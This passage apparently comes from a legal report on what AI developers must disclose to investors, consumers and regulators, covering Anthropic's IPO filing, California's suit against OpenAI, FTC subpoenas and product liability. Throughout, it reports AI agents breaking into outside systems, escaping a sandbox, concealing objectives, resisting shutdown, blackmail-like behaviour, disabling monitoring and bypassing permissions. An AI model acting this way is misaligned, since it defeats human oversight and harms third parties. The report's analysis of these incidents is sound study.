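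| Subject | What Anthropic says has happened | What it says could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Four models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems | Autonomous AI could do harm "independently and at scale" |
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other weapons | Misuse in areas such as biology could do more harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks have done |
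| Oversight | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | Its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline |
| Self-preservation | AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | Self-preserving behavior could lead to harmful actions without human involvement |
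| AI-run research | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research | Misaligned models could undermine that work, and flaws could pass into later models |

Mills reports that in one of the break-ins, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

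Anthropic also warns that misaligned behavior in its internal use of AI "could" result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". This warning is harder to defend, because that had arguably happened already. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how one of Anthropic's models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and emailed a researcher. Anthropic could answer that an escape during a test is not internal use, and that it disclosed the four break-ins elsewhere in the document. A court that read the risk factors as a whole would probably find the second answer persuasive.

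Anthropic presents regulation mainly as a threat to its business. It says in its S-1 that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers the S-1. Cal OES could compare the filing with Anthropic's confidential internal-use summaries, and would have reason to ask for an explanation if the summaries were much bleaker.

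### The same findings in Anthropic's safety reports

According to Mills, Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was more critical in its own investigation of the incidents, which identified two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards and considered these cases more serious.

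The two accounts are consistent, because a model can act recklessly while doing exactly the task it was given. But an investor who read only the reassurance would think the problem less serious than Anthropic's investigators did. The company's best defense is that the investigation is public on its website and therefore part of the total mix of information available to investors.

By contrast, the blackmail behavior sounds worse in Mills's summary of the S-1 than in the research. Anthropic describes scenarios that its researchers simulated, and says it has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. A company selling shares takes little legal risk by overstating a danger, because buyers sue when they have paid too much.

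Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that Claude had made the company's own research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, The Next Web reports. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models. This wording was not in the version filed a week earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

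Anthropic based the addition on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not on an accident. An S-1 has to stay accurate until it takes effect, so a company in the middle of an offering may have to publish a forecast about its models that it could otherwise have kept private for months. The August and November statements may use different measures, so they do not show how much changed in between.

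In a passage Carpenter quotes, Anthropic also warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". The August report gives a reason: according to The Next Web, the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored so high that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that report also covered two unreleased internal models. One of them, Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Neither Mills nor Ortutay lists Model 2 among the S-1's disclosures. A general warning about "future models" is less useful than a statement that a more capable model already exists, though a prospectus does not have to name every model in development.

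The most serious challenge to the S-1's disclosures may come from a later Axios report that unreleased models resisted containment. If that report is accurate and Anthropic knew of the problem by November 18, shareholders could argue that the S-1 presented capabilities outrunning safeguards as a risk when it was already happening. Anthropic would reply that it had disclosed the break-ins and the growing difficulty of oversight.

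The risk reports also differ from the S-1 in attempting an overall judgment. In an earlier report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models inside powerful organizations as "very low, but higher than for previous models". METR, which reviewed a later assessment, thought the risk was probably low but that Anthropic had not shown it. Risk factors usually list harms for investors that "could" occur, without indicating which ones the company expects.

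### Nearly 70,000 words

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, according to a chart that Mills published. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts that at about 30% of the filing.

Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with a 50,400-word risk section, is a better comparison than Meta, whose 15,600-word section dates from its 2012 IPO as Facebook. Long risk sections are evidently normal for new technology companies now, even when nobody expects their products to escape human control. Much of Anthropic's section also covers risks unrelated to dangerous models, such as the company's dependence on a few large customers, local opposition to data centers and a dispute with the Pentagon.

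A long risk section gives a company some legal protection, because more specific warnings make it harder for investors to claim that a loss surprised them. Courts sometimes dismiss suits over forecasts that came with specific cautions. But a warning does not excuse a false statement elsewhere in the document, and judges can discount an important fact if the company scattered or buried it. SEC rules partly address this by requiring a summary of no more than two pages whenever the risk section exceeds 15 pages.

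Companies still have an incentive to add words, because an unnecessary warning does them almost no harm, while a missing one could lead to a lawsuit. Readers then have to find what matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he adds that "the parts that count still count". In Anthropic's case those parts include the break-ins, the weapons finding and the November sentence about accelerating research, all of which an investor could read in a minute if they appeared together.

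Candid disclosure can also create legal risk. Chakravorti notes a warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If someone used Claude to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would quote the company's admission that its models can provide meaningful help. The company's lawyers therefore have to be specific enough to satisfy shareholders without giving injured plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

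### Does Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI closely, says that in its S-1 Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound like a normal company. Mills takes nearly the opposite view, calling the S-1 "unusually candid" and its warnings the most extreme in the history of IPOs.

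Anthropic's S-1 is startling compared with other companies' filings, but much milder than what the company's own people say elsewhere. Its main sentence on catastrophic risk begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and says that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

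Mowshowitz is right about the wording, because "Concerns have been raised" would be true even if Anthropic's management thought the concerns were silly. A sentence stating that the chief executive puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more would have been shorter and told investors more. But a lawsuit over the omission would be hard to win, because Amodei's estimate was already public and Hubinger was giving his own estimate.

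The charge that Anthropic plays things down is weaker where the company discusses its commercial incentives. It says that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the company as also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its AI systems build better ones. These passages give a skeptical investor good reason to doubt that the company would slow down on its own.

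Slowing down would also be expensive for Anthropic. Rijo reports that the company has about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to Mills, some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic held back a model because of an alignment finding, it could end up paying for computers it did not need. That makes such a finding more likely to be material, even if the model never harms anyone.

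### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the S-1 covers how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". The statement would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule the AI. He says the S-1 mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

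A prospectus exists to inform investors. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that companies must outline the risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. Because Chakravorti accepts that this is the purpose of a prospectus, he asks for a second document.

His examples do little to support his argument. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content. They come from a register of AI harms he created, and he does not attribute any of them to Anthropic's products. A company has no duty to warn its investors about every harm AI has done. His stronger point is that harm to outsiders can hurt shareholders by leading to lawsuits and regulation, in which case securities law may already require the company to discuss it.

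Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives Chakravorti another argument. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires the company to report to its stockholders on these matters at least every two years. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. The report would be a natural place for the information he wants, though the statute doesn't require test results or a list of incidents.

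Investors who find the safety disclosures alarming can sell their shares or decline to buy any, but they have little power to change the company's decisions. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board.

### What other developers have filed

In June 2026, Axios expected the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to list during the year at valuations of more than $1 trillion each (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). SpaceX listed first. Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. SpaceX's risk factors also had to cover rockets and satellites, so its investors probably read far less about AI than Anthropic's did. The page count alone cannot show whether SpaceX left out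 anything important about xAI's models.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years and can update their risk factors a little at a time. In 2018, Microsoft warned shareholders that AI algorithms might be flawed and their training data biased. Alphabet soon added a warning that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems. None of these companies has a single document comparable to Anthropic's S-1, which had to describe the whole business from scratch.

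Their size also reduces what they must disclose. Gemini's hacking of three companies, for example, was much like the break-ins described in Anthropic's S-1. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could plausibly decide that the episode was immaterial to its shareholders. Anthropic sells little besides its models, so it could not easily call its own break-ins immaterial. The public may therefore learn less about a larger company's model than about an equally dangerous one from a smaller company.

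Mowshowitz writes in *AI #172* that OpenAI has also filed to go public, but the company does not appear to have released a registration statement by early December 2026. A company that begins with a confidential draft must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. In its filing, OpenAI could not safely write that its agents "might" break into another company, because they did so in July. It would also have to describe California's lawsuit over the attack if the case is material. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety controls, which the company would also have to explain to investors.

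## When does a claim about safety become deception?

Consumer-protection law applies to a company's public claims about its products, even if the company is private and nobody has been hurt. It doesn't usually require an AI developer to announce a test result. But if the developer has claimed that a model is safe, a result that contradicts the claim can make repeating it unlawful. The result doesn't have to involve catastrophic risk. California sued OpenAI under this kind of law in November 2026.

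### The federal tests

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out three conditions for deception:

- A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
- Consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

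The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also judges materiality from the consumer's point of view, so a fact too small to move a large company's share price can still be material.

Suppose a developer advertises that its AI agent never exceeds the permissions a user sets. Its engineers then find that the agent gets around them in one out of 200 tasks. No one has been hurt, so the developer has no critical safety incident to report, and it has no public shareholders to inform. But the advertisement is false, and people deciding whether to give the agent access to their email would want to know that.

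A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the detector was only 53% accurate on general writing. An AI developer that says its monitoring catches nearly all escape attempts therefore needs test results to support the claim. If a later test undermines those results, the developer can't safely leave the claim on its website, because it is still making the claim as long as it is posted.

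Unfairness is a separate test and doesn't require a misleading statement. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid. The injury must also outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC applied both tests to a hidden danger in *International Harvester* (1984). The company knew that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when a driver loosened the fuel cap, and the resulting fires had killed at least one person. The Commission held that the company's failure to warn customers adequately was unfair but not deceptive. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agent sometimes wipes customers' files could break the law by selling it without a warning, even if it never claimed that the files were safe. The argument is much weaker for a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, because no consumer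 is using the model.

### How a promise can become a false statement

The same rules can apply to technical documents and policy pledges if they influence customers. A hospital's security team may read a system card before buying access to a model, and the FTC would ask how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the card.

| Where the claim appears | Example of a claim | What could make it deceptive |
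|---|---|---|
| System card | The model refuses to help with hacking | Testers found an easy way around the refusals, which the card omits |
| Safety framework | The company monitors all internal use | Engineers know that some systems have no monitoring |
| Voluntary pledge | Outsiders test every major model before release | The company has stopped arranging those tests |

A company that promises outside testing deceives people if it never intended to keep the promise, or if it continues to present outside testing as its current practice after abandoning it. It does not deceive them merely by making the promise sincerely and later changing its mind.

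Leading developers have made several promises of this kind. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would test major new models internally and with outside testers before release, and publish reports on those models' abilities, limits and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

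Neither set of commitments had penalties, but regulators can enforce a voluntary program, as they have in privacy law. American companies could choose whether to join the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe. The FTC brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

The AI pledges would be harder to enforce in this way. Companies that joined the Privacy Shield had to declare publicly that they followed its rules, while the AI pledges are looser and let companies judge much of their own compliance. The 2023 commitments were also meant to last only until regulations covered much the same issues, so a developer might argue that SB 53 has replaced them. In addition, few people choose a chatbot because its developer signed the pledge made in Seoul. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its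 model card, and critics accused the company of breaking its commitments, but no agency appears to have sued.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The suit covers the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents discovered later.

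California Attorney General Bonta's first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended this or that anyone relied on its statements. The table sets out the contrast Bonta draws in the complaint. The allegation about the Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

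| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| It monitored its models robustly | It never put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for |
| Its test environments were strong enough to hold the models | It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
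| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing models |

The claims about oversight and monitoring look strongest because they are specific enough to check against OpenAI's records. The allegation about removed safeguards is weaker because testers often have good reason to switch safeguards off, and OpenAI has said openly that it does so.

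OpenAI itself gave Bonta's office the figure of 80. The figure doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since it could include both major break-ins and brief lapses that harmed nobody. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and according to Headwaters Wire he alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". In the complaint, he says its responses to his subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

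Bonta also uses OpenAI's published alignment findings. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither finding would necessarily have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, but both matter in a deception case because they cast doubt on what OpenAI had said about its monitoring.

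OpenAI could point out that it had already admitted the limits of its internal monitoring in the February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. A careful reader of that card would not have expected constant oversight. But courts and regulators look at the overall impression a company creates, and a caveat in a technical document may not correct a broad reassurance elsewhere. The state could also use the card to show that OpenAI knew about the problem five months before the attack.

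The company might also argue that it was describing its research, not advertising a product. Nike tried a similar defense after an activist accused it of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about how it makes its products can be commercial speech, so the state's consumer laws can apply to them. OpenAI's customers have at least as much reason to care about how it tests its models as Nike's customers had to care about how its shoes were made.

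The second claim is **public nuisance**, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. California argues that unsafe experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them. If the state won only on nuisance, OpenAI might have to change how it tests models, but the ruling would do little to clarify when safety claims are deceptive.

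### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. The fullest version of the statement is in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, which quotes what the company gave CNBC. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since the attack. It lists five steps:

- publishing a detailed technical report;
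- commissioning and publishing a separate independent report;
- notifying the organizations affected;
- strengthening safeguards across its research systems;
- creating a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment.

The company also says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. It promises to keep doing so, to share information and promote "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

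According to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had described some of its new safeguards in August, including more isolated test environments, limits on internet access, tighter control over model weights and more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning.

Most of this concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, but the deception claim is about what it told the public beforehand. Later candor may reduce a penalty, but it doesn't make an earlier statement true. The complaint about being singled out is a weak defense to deception, because each company is responsible for its own claims. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable by industry standards. The two sides contradict each other on cooperation, and the subpoena records should help a judge decide who is right.

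### Why not SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Boone, Smalley and Headwaters Wire don't mention an SB 53 claim either. This is surprising at first, because SB 53 has much larger penalties and would seem to apply if OpenAI failed to do the monitoring its framework promised.

One likely reason is that the older law is easier to use. Under it, California doesn't have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI can't rely on SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements. State emergency officials had also told legislators that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That wouldn't prevent a claim that OpenAI made misleading statements or violated its own framework, but OpenAI's lawyers would bring it up. SB 53 could still become part of the case later, because a violation of almost any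 law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The older law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum for the two defendants would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion.

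In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The trial judge had counted each marketing communication as a violation. OpenAI's statements about its research probably reached fewer consumers than an advertising campaign would, and the state would need evidence of how many people saw them.

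Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI return money that people lost and give up profits from the alleged practices. Those amounts may be hard to prove, since the main model in the attack was never offered for sale. An order requiring OpenAI to change its monitoring could affect the company more than the payments would.

### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. The suit is about ChatGPT, the public product, and names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

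The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's marketing with what the state says ChatGPT does. OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission" and has assured parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters. It also objects to advertisements that promote ChatGPT for farming, business and health without warning that it can be wrong.

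Some of Florida's evidence is weak. The state cites a study in which about 45% of AI answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news, but the study covered several chatbots, so that figure isn't ChatGPT's error rate. Altman's boast that GPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" might be exaggeration that no reasonable person would take literally. A specific assurance to parents is more promising for the state, because parents rely on it when they decide whether a child may use the product.

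The Florida Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Internal warnings would help the state show that OpenAI knew its assurances were doubtful. The case could therefore reveal safety findings that OpenAI never had to report, even though it does not concern escaped agents. The state brought no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

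More states followed on October 14, when a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing when California filed. Private lawsuits over injuries are separate from these cases.

Many states also responded to the Hugging Face attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told Altman in an August 3 letter that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also told OpenAI to preserve records of the attack, earlier intrusions by its models, staff requests for more safeguards, and notes that agents had reportedly left for future versions of themselves. Those records could include raw alignment findings that no statute requires OpenAI to publish.

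The 15 officials also demanded that OpenAI stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The demand is understandable after July, but a long halt would leave OpenAI with fewer dangerous results to disclose without making its models any less capable.

### The federal subpoenas

The FTC sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) in Axios. Each was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations.

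An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concern possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency began its investigation in the summer. It asked for both marketing materials and incident records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what their engineers knew at the time. A subpoena does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, and by early December the FTC had not announced a case against either company over these incidents.

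The FTC generally keeps documents it obtains this way confidential, so the public may learn little unless the FTC sues. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so such cases often end in a settlement order that lasts 20 years. If the company later breaks the order, it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A first case would therefore matter mainly by making the developer's later safety claims much riskier.

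### What OpenAI promised California in 2025

OpenAI has also made safety promises directly to a law enforcement official, California Attorney General Rob Bonta. When it reorganized its business in October 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta, who then allowed the reorganization to go ahead. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can order safety measures or halt a release.

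If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California may be able to enforce it without proving that any consumer was misled, an option the state lacks with a public pledge. The agreement could also support a deception claim if OpenAI told the public that the committee had reviewed a model when it had not.

It may be less useful in the Hugging Face case, because a power to halt releases would not have contained a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The important question is whether the committee knew how OpenAI was testing that model and had a chance to object. The complaint's caption doesn't list the agreement among the claims, but its terms could still help Bonta show what OpenAI had agreed to do.

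### Would companies just say less?

A cautious company may stop making safety claims if any of them can become evidence in a lawsuit. California's case gives this objection some force, because Bonta relies on the number of incidents that OpenAI gave his office and on research that OpenAI published. An executive at another company might conclude that OpenAI would be better off if it had looked less closely for problems or kept quiet about them.

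But the deception claim is about OpenAI's reassurances, and the company's admissions are evidence that those reassurances were wrong. A developer that had described its monitoring accurately from the beginning would have faced little risk under deception law from publishing the same research. In a nuisance claim, however, a candid account of dangerous testing could help the state even if the company had never made a misleading statement.

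AI safety disclosures may follow the same course as privacy policies. The FTC began bringing cases over false privacy promises in the late 1990s, but a website with no privacy policy had no promise to break. In 2003 California passed a law requiring commercial sites that collected Californians' personal information to post a policy and follow it, but many sites wrote long, vague policies that committed them to very little.

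SB 53 does something similar for the largest AI developers by requiring them to publish frameworks and risk summaries. The objection is therefore weakest for catastrophic risk and strongest for voluntary pledges, smaller developers and findings about lesser harms, where companies can stop publishing. Even the largest developers can use vaguer wording, such as replacing "we monitor every agent" with "we use monitoring where appropriate". This change harms the public more if the first claim was true and lawyers removed it as a precaution than if it was false.

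Judges can reduce that incentive when they set penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law directs them to consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was. A company that corrects a mistaken claim soon after a bad test result should pay far less than one that keeps repeating it.

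## What must customers, users and affected outsiders be told?

Whether a developer has broken deception law depends on what it has said. Product liability law can require a developer to warn users of a danger even if it has never made a claim about safety. Business customers rely mainly on their contracts. If a model breaks into an outsider's computer, the outsider may have no clear right to be told.

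### The duty to warn users

Product liability is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the *Restatements*, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute. Under the current Restatement on products, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. An injured user generally has to prove that:

- the maker knew about the risk or should have known;
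- the risk was not obvious, and the maker's warnings about it were inadequate;
- an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

A safety finding makes it much easier to prove that a developer knew of a risk. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that nobody could have known of the risk with the best scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose own engineers recorded the problem cannot use that defense. A developer that avoids testing can still be held responsible, because courts expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. If other labs have published tests in which agents delete files to free up space, the developer of a similar agent should expect a court to ask why it didn't test for that behavior.

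Proving that a warning would have helped is often harder. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot starts agreeing with users' delusions in long conversations. A notice on the sign-up page might not have stopped an adult who was already delusional, but a parent who read it might have kept a teenager off the service. Some states help the injured person by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning. A warning does not excuse a dangerous design that the developer could reasonably have fixed.

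These rules suit alignment findings better than capability findings. People want to know that an agent may ignore their instructions, but a warning that a model can help make a chemical weapon doesn't protect anyone from a user who wants to make one. Victims of an attack would therefore have to argue that the developer designed the model badly or released it carelessly. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so a shop that loses a week's sales because an agent took its website offline would normally have to sue under its contract.

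### Warnings after release

Developers often discover problems in models that people are already using. Many states then impose a narrower duty. The Restatement asks whether a reasonable seller would have sent a warning, and says that one would if:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably do not know about the risk;
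- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on what they learn;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer of a hosted chatbot can email its account holders or put a notice in the app at almost no cost, so most disputes would be about whether the risk was substantial. Like a company that sold lawnmowers 20 years ago, a developer that has published a model's weights may have no idea who has them now, since anyone may have copied them.

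Illinois courts generally do not require manufacturers to warn about defects they first discover after a product has left their control, as the state's Supreme Court described in *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Company* (2011). This rule fits hosted models poorly because they never leave the developer's servers. An injured user could argue that the developer supplies the product again in every session and so owes the full duty to warn each time.

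### What courts have decided about chatbots

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, let most of her claims proceed, including failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

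The ruling removed an obstacle for later plaintiffs but did not establish that anyone was liable, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a warning would have made a difference. Conway's distinction between design and ideas could matter for alignment findings. An agent's tendency to bypass permissions looks like a design defect, while a developer could argue that bad advice is an idea.

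As of early December 2026, no injury suit against OpenAI appears to have produced a final judgment on the duty to warn. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which would help prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help, which suggests that another warning would not have saved him. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

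Other plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned people about a dangerous user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by an anonymous woman, Jane Doe, whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and send them to her family and clients. She alleges that OpenAI shut down his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and restored it. Doe says OpenAI later called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts.

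American law generally does not require people to protect others from a third party. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist. Doe can reply that its staff had read the man's chats, which named people he was targeting, and that she had contacted the company.

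OpenAI has a better argument where it had no such notice. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If courts base the duty on what staff actually saw, a developer that reviews more conversations will have to warn more people. That could discourage useful monitoring unless courts also ask what a careful company would have noticed.

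### What business customers can expect

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model usually accepts the developer's standard terms. The largest customers may negotiate better ones, which outsiders rarely see. The public documents that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 promised little about safety findings:

| Subject | What the standard documents provided |
|---|---|
| Model changes | Advance notice before retiring a model, which Anthropic set at 60 days or more for publicly released models |
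| Security incidents | Prompt notice if a breach exposed personal data that the developer was handling for the customer |
| New test results | No general promise to tell customers |
| Reliability | No guarantee that answers would be accurate, and a duty on customers to check them |
| Compensation | In most cases, no more than the customer had paid in the previous 12 months |

These terms cover changes to the model better than changes in what the developer knows about it. A bank might choose a fixed version of a model so that it behaves consistently. If the developer learns in June that this version sometimes hides failed transactions from its user, the developer does not have to send a notice of a model change, because the model has not changed. The bank might find out from the next system card, if the developer mentions the old version there.

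A customer with bargaining power can ask for more disclosure. A useful contract clause would require the developer to report, within a fixed number of days, any test result showing that the model bypasses permissions, conceals errors or reaches systems outside its task. The developer will want to limit the clause to serious and confirmed results, because its engineers may see minor misbehavior every day.

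Disclaimers do not protect a developer that commits fraud, and a California statute prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for it. In *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a California appeals court listed situations in which silence can amount to fraud even between ordinary business partners, such as when one side knows an important fact that the other cannot discover, actively hides an important fact, or tells only part of the truth. A salesperson who praises an AI agent's reliability to a hospital while knowing that the agent forged records in last week's test would be taking a serious risk.

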